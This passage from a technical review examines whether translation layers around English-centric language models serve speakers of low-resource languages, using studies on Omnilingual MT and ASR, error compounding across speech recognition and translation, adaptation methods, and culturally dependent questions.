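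The team then built two kinds of translator from this material. OMT-LLaMA, like a chatbot, is a single network that reads a prompt and continues it. The researchers took Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them further on the multilingual text and translations. They finished with instruction examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded high automatic translation scores. OMT-LLaMA can write in roughly 1,000 languages and can use example translations placed in its prompt.

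OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and two parts, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Its encoder comes from OmniSONAR, an earlier Meta model that gives sentences with the same meaning nearly the same numerical representation across 1,600 languages. The decoder can therefore learn from text that has no translation. For example, the encoder converts a Wolof sentence into its representation, and the decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from it. This training improved results for 105 of the 114 languages that received it, with an average gain of 5.2 chrF++ points.

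Representing a whole sentence with a single vector loses detail, so the researchers next gave the decoder access to the encoder's output for each token. They trained the decoder alone on translations, then trained the encoder and decoder together. The finished model can translate from 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

### Why the small models beat a large one

Alastruey and colleagues compared their models with general and specialised open models on BOUQuET, a new test set in 275 languages whose texts were originally written in several languages, not only English. The table gives chrF++ scores and groups languages by how many translated sentences or documents the researchers could find: more than 50 million for high-resource languages, between 40,000 and 1 million for low-resource ones, and between 1,000 and 40,000 for very low-resource ones.

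| Model | Into English, high | Into English, low | Into English, very low | From English, high | From English, low | From English, very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 65.1 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| OMT-NLLB 3B | 64.0 | 37.4 | 28.4 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 17.5 |
| OMT-LLaMA 1B | 63.0 | 34.7 | 24.1 | 56.5 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| NLLB-200 3B | 61.5 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
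| Gemma 3 27B | 65.3 | 34.8 | 27.4 | 62.6 | 24.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 60.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 52.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

The most useful comparison is between Llama 3 8B and OMT-LLaMA 8B, which is the same model with more training and a larger vocabulary. From English into low-resource languages, Llama 3 8B scores 13.1 and OMT-LLaMA 8B scores 30.8. Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters but scores only 23.7. Extra parameters probably can't make up for words and grammar that were rare in a model's training data. In high-resource languages, which Llama 3 already handled well, Llama 3 70B and OMT-LLaMA 8B score nearly the same.

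The claim that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat the 70-billion-parameter one is based on averages. OMT-LLaMA 1B averages 33.5 over the whole test and Llama 3 70B averages 32.9. But the smaller model scores higher only in mid-resource languages, and it scores lower in both high-resource and very low-resource ones.

The very low-resource scores also mean little by themselves. When NLLB-200 or OMT-NLLB didn't support a language, the researchers had the model write in a related or neighbouring language instead, and both models still averaged 17.5. A score of 18.8 may therefore not mean the text is usable. The comparison also leaves out Google Translate, Gemini and Claude.

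### How many languages it covers

Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations from 1 to 5 on how well they preserve the meaning, with deductions for the wrong level of formality or for a sentence that clashes with the rest of its paragraph. They call an average above 2.5 "passable", which roughly means that the system conveys the core meaning of most sentences, and an average of at least 3.5 "good".

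Because people couldn't rate translations from all 1,560 languages, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the human rating from MetricX, an automatic score, and applied it to translations of Bible text into English.

| Predicted rating into English | NLLB-200 | OMT-NLLB | OMT-LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (at least 3.5) | about 130 | about 130 | about 130 |
| Passable (above 2.5) | 221 | 416 | 440 |

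The paper's main gain, from about 200 languages understood "sufficiently well" to more than 400, is in languages that reach the passable level. The number at the good level did not rise. A language can reach the passable level even if the system loses the meaning of four in ten sentences, which is too many for medical questions.

To test writing, the researchers translated Bible text from English into the same 1,560 languages. The other systems scored above roughly the level of random text in 300 to 400 languages, and the Omnilingual models did so in about 1,200. "Non-trivial" quality into about 1,200 languages and from 1,600 means quality above that level. The researchers caution that none of their automatic scores can measure grammar or naturalness in these languages, and that every system often wrote in the wrong language. The models had also trained on other parts of the Bible in most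 of these languages, so they would probably do worse on a farmer's question.

Operators can't currently install the system described in *Omnilingual MT* (2026). The paper refers to "sharing the model", but Meta's page for it offers no model to download, though it describes a leaderboard and evaluation datasets as freely available. NLLB-200 remains the specialised Meta translator that anyone can run.

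### Languages that models can read but not write

Human ratings are the best evidence on translation quality. Three raters scored each sentence translated by OMT-LLaMA and by the strongest competing open system, in 57 directions. In the table, low-resource includes very low-resource, and everything else counts as high-resource.

| Direction | Number | OMT-LLaMA | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource to high-resource | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
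| Low-resource to high-resource | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| High-resource to low-resource | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low-resource to low-resource | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |

The competitors average 2.69 when translating out of low-resource languages and 1.61 when translating into them, which is close to useless. OMT-LLaMA has nearly closed the gap between the two directions, mostly by translating into low-resource languages much better, but its score of 2.99 is still well below good. It beat the competitor in 44 of the 57 directions and never lost by more than 0.3. Both systems mostly got the lowest possible rating when translating from Hausa to Kanuri and from Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

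A model that is weak in a language can still translate it into English, in which it is strong, by using words that resemble those of related languages and the rest of the sentence. To translate into that language, the model must produce the exact words, spellings and endings.

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model first works out an answer largely independently of the output language, then translates it into that language in its last few layers. They hypothesize that failures in this translation step account for a large proportion of poor output.

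To test it, they had two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Aya-23, translate single words, a task where right answers are easy to recognise. They used Google Translate to collect equivalents of 400 English words in 36 languages. The models translated each word from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of the 36 languages, which makes 108 language pairs.

They read words out of the models' intermediate layers with the logit lens, the technique that Schut and colleagues used. If any layer before the last held a correct equivalent in any language except the source, they counted the task as solved. If the final output was then wrong, they counted the error as a translation failure. Suppose a model outputs 40 of 100 words correctly but had the right meaning at some layer for 80. Then 40 of its 60 failures, or two thirds, are translation failures.

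Translation caused more than half of the failures in 78% of language pairs for Llama 3.1 and 65% for Aya-23. The share reached 91% for Llama 3.1 when translating from Spanish into Marathi. Telugu was the main exception. Aya-23 found the right meaning at some layer for only 25% of Telugu words, compared with 85% of Spanish ones, so it mostly failed at reading Telugu. This supports testing inbound and outbound translation separately.

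The method biases the results toward the hypothesis in two ways. First, a correct word in any of 35 languages at any layer counts as success, but the final answer has to be right in one particular language, so some gap between the two success rates would appear even if the hypothesis were false. Second, the reference words came from Google Translate. Bafna and colleagues inspected them, but any remaining errors in low-resource languages would make correct answers look like translation failures.

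Bafna and colleagues say that their finding may not extend beyond single words. For summaries or advice, a correct intermediate answer is hard to define, and grammar may complicate the last step. They tested only two models in full and included none of the languages with the least data. They also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four language pairs. It wrote the target languages better, but translation still accounted for much of its failure.

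In the same study, with Spanish as the source, Aya-23's rate of finding the right meaning was 33 points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English. The output language therefore affected how well the model found the meaning, as well as how well it expressed it. A model that answers in English and leaves the Amharic to a separate translator avoids both problems, provided the translator writes Amharic better than the model does.

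### Adapting a translator to one language or field

If no translator is good enough, an operator can improve one with a modest collection of translated sentences. Fine-tuning trains the translator further on the collection. Retrieval searches the collection for sentences that resemble the one being translated and puts them into the prompt with their translations. Because retrieval leaves the translator unchanged, it also works with chatbots that the operator can't retrain.

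Alastruey and colleagues tried both on an 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA model. They chose 20 languages it handled badly, including Luganda, Wolof and Yoruba, and five with more data, including Swahili and Lingala. The collections ranged from 11,000 pairs for Ngambay, a language of Chad, to 300,000 for Swahili. Scores are in chrF++.

| Method | 20 weak languages, from English | 20 weak languages, into English | Five others, from English | Five others, into English |
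|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 24.1 | 29.9 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| Retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 54.0 |
| Both | 29.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's translation into these languages but worsened its translation into English, by nearly 6 points for the five better-resourced languages. The researchers suspect the cause was repetition in the data, much of which came from collections such as the Bible that pair the same English sentences with many languages. An operator who fine-tunes a model to translate out of English should therefore keep the original model for translating into English.

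Retrieval gave the largest gains into English, about 6 points in both groups, but it needs a large collection of examples. In a separate test over 56 directions, it raised Llama 3 70B's sentence scores by 3.5 points where the database held at least 30,000 examples and by less than 1 point where it held fewer. An operator could adapt a translator to farming by filling such a database with translated farming advice, but these experiments varied only the language and did not test this.

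The choice of starting model mattered more than fine-tuning or retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B with both scored 20.1 from English and 27.9 into English on the 20 weak languages, below OMT-LLaMA with no adaptation. Since OMT-LLaMA isn't available, the nearest option is to fine-tune NLLB-200, as many researchers already do for their own languages.

Some researchers use a better-resourced relative of the target language as a bridge. Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, used two small open models to translate English into Konkani, spoken in western India, and Tunisian Arabic. They gave the models each sentence with its translation into Marathi or Modern Standard Arabic, plus a few examples retrieved from a store of under 1,000.

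Without examples, the models often wrote Marathi or Hindi instead of Konkani, and some chrF++ scores were close to 1. Examples alone brought one model, Hermes, to 29.6, and adding the Marathi version brought it to 30.3. With only 200 test sentences, that difference could easily be chance. Adding the Marathi version did not improve the other model's chrF++ score. Neither model gained consistently in Tunisian Arabic. The paper suggests that the models already represented the dialect fairly well because it shares its script and many words with standard Arabic.

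The experiment also favored the bridge, because the datasets already included the Marathi and standard Arabic sentences. A working layer would have to translate each English sentence into Marathi first, which could introduce errors. Replacing English with the bridge language doesn't look promising either. When Alastruey and colleagues had OMT-LLaMA 8B translate into each language from a major language of the same region, such as Spanish for many Indigenous languages of Mexico, it averaged 30.0 chrF++, compared with 32.8 from English.

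## How errors pass through the chain

In a translation layer, an early mistake reaches every later step, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one.

### One question, one error at a time

In this invented example, the Ugandan farmer asks a fuller question in Luganda: "My cassava leaves have yellow patches, and the pesticide I sprayed did not help. Can I replant the stems?" The right answer is that the plants probably have cassava mosaic disease, which is caused by a virus and can't be cured by any spray, and that she should not replant the stems because they carry the virus. Each row of the table shows one invented error and assumes the other steps work.

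| Step | Error | What the farmer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The program writes a similar-sounding word for "holes" instead of "patches" | Advice about leaf-eating insects |
| Inbound translation | Her word for pesticide also means medicine for people, and the translator picks "medicine" | Probably still the right advice, since the rest of the sentence is about spraying cassava |
| Inbound translation | The translator drops "not", so the spray "did help" | Advice to keep spraying |
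| English-centric model | The model explains how deep and how far apart to plant cassava stems | A fluent answer to a question she didn't ask |
| Outbound translation | "Do not replant the stems" loses its "not" | Advice that spreads the disease |

The last error is the hardest to catch, because the model's English answer was right and an operator who checks only the English records will count this case as a success.

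Real systems make the same kinds of mistake. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, taken from YouTube videos. One speaker asked what causes ringworm. The speech recognition program transcribed this as a nonsense question about hunting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Another question asked for "our country's first satellite". Gemini correctly named India's Aryabhata when given the Telugu text, but answered "Sputnik" when given a human translation into English, which no longer showed that "our country" meant India.

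### The success formula

Let t1 be the share of questions that the layer translates adequately into English, c the share that the model answers correctly in English, and t2 the share of answers that the layer translates back adequately. The whole chain then succeeds on about t1 × c × t2 of questions. With invented values of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, that is about 0.65, so the chain fails on about 35% of questions even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

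The layer beats direct inference only if this product exceeds d, the share of questions that the model handles successfully in the user's own language. If d is 0.55, the layer wins by ten points. If d is 0.70, the layer loses, and t2 would have to reach 0.87 to match direct inference. For a fair comparison, d must include errors in writing the answer, as the layer's figure does, so it can't come from multiple-choice scores.

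By this formula, even a perfect English model, with c at 1, would bring this layer only to 0.76, while raising t2 from 0.80 to 0.95 with the old model would bring it to 0.77. Keeping the same translators therefore limits the gains from McGiff and Nikolov's idea of wrapping them around ever better models. Translators are usually worse at translating into low-resource languages than out of them, so t2 is often the value to improve.

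In better-resourced languages, t2 can be high. In *HealMed* (2026), experts gave machine translations of medical test questions into eight languages an average accuracy rating of 4.72 out of 5. Swahili had the lowest ratings, and it has far more text than most languages that need a translation layer.

### When the formula is wrong

Multiplying the three averages gives only an approximation, because the steps don't fail entirely independently and not every bad translation leads to a bad answer.

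Some questions, such as long ones full of technical terms, are hard at every step. Suppose half the questions are easy, with values of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, and half are hard, with 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65. The averages are still 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80. But the layer now succeeds on 0.90 of the easy half and 0.44 of the hard half, or 0.67 overall, because failures at different steps tend to fall on the same questions. Success at one step can also make the next step harder. A correct answer is often longer and more specific than an evasive one, so it may be harder to translate back.

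The model can also recover from a bad translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traced many wrong answers on a multilingual mathematics test to mistakes in the human-translated questions. In one question "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models still solved it by working out what the question meant.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much translation errors lower models' accuracy in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. They took five English test sets that the commercial translator DeepL had translated into 20 European languages and used language models to mark the errors. After they controlled for whether a model could solve the English original, an error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. Among questions that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points, so most errors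 did not lead to a wrong answer.

To include recovery, let r be the share of badly translated questions that the model still answers correctly. The formula becomes (t1 × c + (1 − t1) × r) × t2. If r is 0.78, 7 points below c, the success rate of the layer in the example rises from 0.65 to 0.68. This is close to the best case, because many of the marked errors were probably too small to make a translation inadequate, and most of the tests offered answer options that help a model guess what the question meant. The measured drop is probably also too small because the errors were marked automatically, and even the best marker, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators about where they were.

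A model can recover from a translation error when the rest of the question contradicts it, as with the medicine that the farmer sprayed on her cassava, but not when the wrong version also makes sense. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, the translation changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation. Mistranslated doses are a similar risk, because a question about 20 millilitres looks as reasonable as one about 2.

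### Why many users need speech

*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), from the farming organisation Digital Green, starts from the fact that a farmer in a field can talk much more easily than type. Other farmers can't read or write well, which is why Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) gave their Indian farming chatbot spoken input and output in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering*.

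Some languages also have no standard writing system. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes working services that mostly run an English model behind separate translation programs. The services' developers found no standard writing system for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, so two people can spell the same sentence differently and both be right. This makes it hard to train a speech recogniser and count its errors.

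### What Omnilingual ASR covers

Meta released Omnilingual ASR, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, in November 2025. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system transcribes more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no speech recogniser had covered before. Anyone can download it, unlike Omnilingual MT, the translator that Meta described four months later.

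Character error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters for every 100 in the correct transcript. The largest model averages 3.1 in the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech, and 18.0 in the 546 languages with less than 10 hours. Its rate is 10 or lower in 78% of the 1,570 languages in one breakdown, but in only 195 (36%) of the 546 with less than 10 hours.

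At a character error rate of 10%, a five-letter word would have a 41% chance of containing an error if errors were independent (1 − 0.9⁵). Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of damaged words is lower, but still well above 10%.

The test recordings also overstate the model's accuracy, because for most languages they come from a collection made up mainly of religious readings. One version of the model had a character error rate of 2.9 on that collection and 20.3 on recordings that Meta commissioned from speakers. The second set contains many languages with less data, which accounts for some of the difference.

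A user can help a speech recognition model transcribe a language it was not trained on by supplying a few recordings with their transcripts. In 32 such languages, the average character error rate was 14.4% with ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples.

### Error rates in ordinary speech

People asking for advice speak spontaneously rather than as if reading aloud. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers on people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages. It measured word errors, which run higher than character errors because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. The largest Omnilingual model averaged 52.3 errors per 100 words. A smaller Omnilingual model averaged 31.5 after further training on the same kind of recordings.

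Luganda did best, falling from 31.9 errors to 11.2. Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, fell from 85.2 to 36.6, and Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, was still at 69.2. This work used about 120 hours of recordings per language, which most low-resource languages don't have. The further-trained model also needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory and runs four to five times slower than real time on a single processor thread, so a ten-second question would take 40 to 50 seconds to transcribe. A version with a simpler output stage averages 35.0 errors and runs about four times faster than real time.

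Speech recognition error rates vary a good deal with the recordings. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested unscripted speech in 14 African languages. A large Omnilingual model averaged 32.2 word errors per 100 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32.1, while Sahara-v2, made by the researchers' company, Intron Health, averaged 23.8. In Swahili, all three were below 8. *PazaBench* (2026), which compared recognisers in 39 African languages, found the lowest median error rates in the Omnilingual family.

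Word error rate is a poor guide to how many questions keep their meaning, because it counts a wrong "the" as heavily as a wrong crop, pest or quantity. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that Google's recogniser had an acceptable word error rate of 16.2% in Hindi but ranked only seventh when farming terms were given more weight. Many of the recordings had several people talking, and isolating the main speaker cut word errors by up to two thirds in the languages where such recordings were common.

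Word error rate can also overstate how wrong a transcript is. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, found a word error rate of 78.8% in Yoruba but a character error rate of 30.5%. When they scored the separate features of each sound, such as whether the lips round, the error rate was 15.1%, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. But the models did worst on tone, which can be the only difference between two Yoruba words, so a translator may still pick the wrong one.

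### Speech errors on top of translation errors

Akkiraju and colleagues measured the combined effect of the two kinds of error. They tried two recognisers and two translators, and the table gives results for the better of each. Gemini scored each answer from 1 to 5. It was grading its own answers, which is not ideal, but its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of native Telugu speakers.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
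|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 | 2.55 | 1.41 |
| Telugu text from the recogniser | 3.40 | 2.34 | not tested |
| Correct Telugu text, machine-translated into English | 3.05 | 2.67 | 2.21 |
| Recogniser's text, machine-translated into English | 2.80 | 2.45 | 1.96 |

Recognition errors lower Gemini's score by 0.23 points, translation errors by 0.58, and both together by 0.83. Translation lowers its score whether or not the transcript contains errors. Llama gains so much from English that it scores higher on a translation of a faulty transcript than on perfect Telugu, but its score of 1.96 is still bad.

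These results allow a rough check on the multiplication. Most answers seem to have scored close to 1 or 5, so an average of 3.63 corresponds to about 66% right. By the same conversion, Gemini keeps 91% of its right answers when the text contains speech recognition errors. With a human English translation it scored 3.52, or 63% right, and it keeps 81% of those right answers when a machine translation replaces the human one. Multiplying 63% by these two rates gives about 47%, and the measured figure is 45%. The test leaves out t2, because the researchers did not translate the answers back into Telugu.

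*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) also supports treating speech recognition as a multiplier on the chain's overall performance. Recognition errors lowered the scores of strong and weak models by a similar proportion, so a better model does not recover what the recogniser lost. A single wrong character sometimes changed the question.

Transcripts can lose punctuation as well as words. In *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026), a study of Nepali speech, missing punctuation alone cut the quality score of the English translation by 20.7%.

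One way around this is to give the audio directly to a model that accepts speech. For Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 and a specially trained speech translator both beat Omnilingual ASR followed by a separate translator. Jung and Choi found a similar advantage for noisy Korean recordings. In Telugu, the result depended on the recogniser. Gemini scored 3.28 from the audio, higher than the 3.09 from the weaker recogniser's transcripts but not higher than the score from the better recogniser, which was trained on about 900 hours of Telugu speech.

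### The round-trip study

The Telugu experiment ends with the English answer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, published in April 2026, tests translation in both directions. Each model translated 200 English texts through four languages in turn and then back into English. The study used eight such sequences, including an African one (Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic) and a South American one (Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani).

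Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the returned English with the original. It took 1 point off for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, so a very bad translation can score below zero. A score of 80 is the usual pass mark.

| Model | High-resource sequences | African | South American | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
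| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 88.9 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 87.6 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |

The models perform almost equally on high-resource languages, but an average over low-resource languages can hide a model's failure on some of them. Gemma 4, for example, is usable in the African sequence but useless in the South American one. Gemini is the only model in the study that isn't open, so the results can't show how Claude or ChatGPT would compare.

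Averages are also a poor guide to how often a translation is good enough. In the two low-resource sequences, 59.2% of Gemini's texts came back with a score of 80 or more, compared with 32.0% for the next model. Each text goes through five translations. If all five were equally reliable, each would succeed about 90% of the time for Gemini and 80% for the next model. A translation layer uses two translations, so t1 × t2 would be about 0.81 and 0.64. These rough estimates are probably too high for Quechua or Guarani, because translating into Spanish or Portuguese is much easier and raises the average.

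Informal texts had the lowest pass rate across all models and sequences, at 30.8%, compared with 61.5% for texts that tested plain logical meaning. People asking a voice service for help are likely to speak informally.

A text can come back correct even when an intermediate translation was wrong or awkward. The researchers argue that this matters less with current models, which tend to keep awkward phrasing rather than fix it. However, the researchers had no speakers check the intermediate translations.

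### Repairs and what they cost the user

An operator can have the service read the question back before answering it. Playing the Luganda transcript aloud lets the farmer notice that it has "holes" instead of "patches". Playing the English version translated back into Luganda also checks the inbound translation. If the recogniser gets 90% of questions right, the invented layer's success rate drops from 0.65 to 0.58. A read-back that corrects four in five of the damaged questions raises it to 0.66.

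The read-back adds an extra exchange to every question the farmer asks, including those translated correctly the first time. It can also raise false alarms. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), native speakers translated English sentences into a low-resource language and back, and "toad" came back as both "frog" and "salamander". The read-back can miss errors too. If the translator turned the farmer's word for pesticide into "medicine", translating it back may well produce the word she used, and she will confirm the wrong translation.

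In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), English speakers judging Spanish translations found it helpful to see the text translated back into English. They were comparing two texts on a screen, which is easier than remembering a spoken one. Translating a user's message back to them also doesn't catch errors in translating the answer, unless the service checks the answer too.

A quality estimation program scores a translation without comparing it to a human one, so that the service can hold back doubtful translations. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested such a program on database questions translated into five Indian languages. Native speakers found that 37% to 40% of the translations the program flagged had changed the meaning, compared with 4% to 8% of the others.

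At the published rates, the program would flag about 260 of every 1,000 Marathi translations, 97 of them wrong, and miss 30 wrong ones. Blocking the flagged translations would stop three quarters of the errors but also refuse more than 160 good translations. In Telugu, the program would flag about 60 of every 1,000 translations, 24 of them wrong, and miss 75 wrong ones, so blocking would stop only a quarter of the errors. A user whose answer the service blocks gets nothing and cannot know whether the translation was good.

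A glossary gives the translator fixed translations for important terms, such as crops, pests, chemicals and units. It takes none of the user's time, but someone has to compile it, and a wrong entry will spoil every question that uses it. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) gave a model a false definition of the French idiom for having goosebumps, saying it meant feeling indifferent. The model's written reasoning noted the contradiction, but its translation still followed the false definition. A glossary also can't help when the recogniser has already transcribed the wrong word.

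The service can also send difficult cases to a person who speaks the language and knows the subject, such as a farm adviser or a nurse. The user then waits, perhaps until the next working day, and someone else learns about a question that may be private. At the rates above, a reviewer would read 260 Marathi translations to correct 97, and the good ones, which blocking would refuse, would still reach users. The 75 wrong Telugu translations would still go out because the program never flagged them. It is safer to send every question where an error could injure someone, such as one about doses, to a person, whatever the score.

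## Questions that depend on local knowledge

Even a translation layer that made no errors could fail the Ugandan farmer. The English-centric model might lack information about where in her district she can get healthy cassava stems, or it might recommend a product sold in the United States but not in Uganda. Questions about land law, school admissions, funerals or the meaning of a proverb raise the same problem, because the model's training text contains little about most of the places where people speak low-resource languages.

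### Three kinds of loss

Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge in every language, so a better translator can't help. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on open-ended questions in English and in Igbo, a Nigerian language. For six of the eight, scores for cultural accuracy and richness of detail were low in both languages and did not differ significantly between them. Igbo prompts mostly made the writing worse. *Afri-MCQA* also suggests that models lack the knowledge, since open models tested in English did considerably better on general exam questions than on questions about African culture.

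Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but answers correctly only when the question is in the local language. For example, Gemini correctly answered a Telugu quiz question about "our country's first satellite" but got the English version wrong, which no longer pointed to India.

Finally, translating a message into English can remove part of its meaning. In Luganda, a *ssenga* is a father's sister, who traditionally teaches her nieces about sex and marriage. If a girl asks a health service whether to take a problem to her *ssenga*, the English model receives only the word "aunt".

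### Standard tests and real requests

Liu and colleagues' *Is Translation All You Need?* tested whether translation works as well on people's real requests as on standard benchmarks. The paper started with six benchmarks in 24 languages, covering mathematics, cause and effect, inference, paraphrase, factual questions and summaries. Its main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, both now several generations old. It classed a language as high-resource if that language made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Arabic and Korean therefore count as low-resource, along with Swahili and Quechua.

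| Method | GPT-3.5, high-resource | GPT-3.5, low-resource | Llama 2, high-resource | Llama 2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the original language | 50.8 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| Original question, reasoning in English | 59.6 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Google Translate, then reasoning in English | 61.4 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| NLLB-200, then reasoning in English | 57.3 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

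The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because the model reasons in English in both. Google Translate added about 2 points for GPT-3.5 in high-resource languages and 9 in low-resource ones. For Llama 2, it added 5 points in high-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones. On the mathematics problems, better translations generally went with higher scores.

Most of these benchmarks began as English questions, which favours translation. Liu and colleagues therefore took real requests in ten languages from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They used 100 requests for most languages and as few as 53 for others. Each model answered both the original request and a Google translation of it into English, and the reply to the English version was translated back. GPT-4o scored both replies from 1 to 10.

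In Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, GPT-3.5 did better more often with the original request than with a translation. In the low-resource languages, the better method varied by language. Llama 2 did better with translation in all ten languages.

GPT-4o also judged that 30% to 74% of the requests, depending on the language, needed local cultural knowledge. On those requests, GPT-3.5 again did better with the originals in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, but often did better with translations in the low-resource languages. Llama 2 still did better with translations in every language. The "cultural" label is rather loose. For example, it was applied to a Chinese request to write a polished script from an argument about helping someone move things. The win rates also depend on a single model's judgement, and with 100 requests a lead of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

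Liu and colleagues ran a firmer test with M3Exam, a set of exam questions that people wrote in each language, including one about a Swahili proverb. They used the language and social science exam papers and added two models trained heavily on Chinese, Qwen1.5 and Yi. Translation lowered both models' scores in Chinese but helped them in some other languages, especially Yi. It helped Llama 2 in every language and had mixed effects on GPT-3.5. On Chinese news summaries, Qwen scored 41.3 working entirely in Chinese and 31.3 with Google Translate.

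Liu and colleagues conclude that prompts in the user's own language are more promising for culture-related tasks. Their results support this for languages with plenty of text, when the model was trained on it. But speakers of such languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, don't need a translation layer. For languages that do need one, translation often gave better results even on cultural requests, so the exception for questions about local custom applies mainly where the model already handles the language well.

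### Weak support from other studies

Wu and colleagues cite two more 2025 studies as evidence that translation fails on culturally grounded tasks. Neither gives the claim much support.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, made reasoning models think in a chosen language by supplying the first word or phrase of their reasoning. On a test of customs and daily life in 30 countries, thinking in the local language instead of English raised scores by an average of 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. If Oceania here means Australia and New Zealand, the models thought in English both times and the 2.9 points are noise. On mathematics, thinking in Swahili instead of English cut the average score from 57.4% to 25.9%.

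Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained a small model on millions of questions about pictures of people, places and objects from 42 countries, using facts from the public database Wikidata. The model's average score over seven tests rose by 5.0 points, but much of that came from a 15.1-point gain on a single test of naming people and things. On the three tests of cultural understanding, it gained between 1.6 and 3.6 points. The study did not compare translated with untranslated questions. Its results suggest that training can supply some missing knowledge, at least the kind that Wikidata records, which includes little about manners or unwritten rules.

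Global-MMLU has a subset of "culturally sensitive" questions, which seems like the right test of local knowledge. On this subset, Wu and colleagues found that translation beat working in the original language by 22.4 points in Yoruba, 8.8 in Sinhala and 6.2 in Swahili. The gains on culturally neutral questions were smaller, at 17.4, 6.8 and 5.2 points.

The reason is probably which cultures the questions cover. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people label 2,850 of the original English exam questions. The labelers marked 28% as needing cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions with a single culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture, and most of the Western ones were about the United States. Translating a Yoruba version of a question about American history into English brings it closer to the text the model learned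 from. The subset can't show how translation affects questions about Yoruba history.

### Questions that local people wrote

Newer studies use questions from the places concerned. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 practical questions in 14 languages, including Khmer, Kazakh and Bengali but none from sub-Saharan Africa. The question writers left out hints about the country, as real users tend to. In one Chinese example, the model must work out which late-August festival the user means before it can advise on flowers.

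With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in their original languages and 36.4% after GPT-4o had translated them into English. Lin and colleagues think translation dilutes the cultural context. For example, the model can infer from a question in Khmer that the user is probably Cambodian, but not from the English version. Searching the web in English may also have turned up less useful pages.

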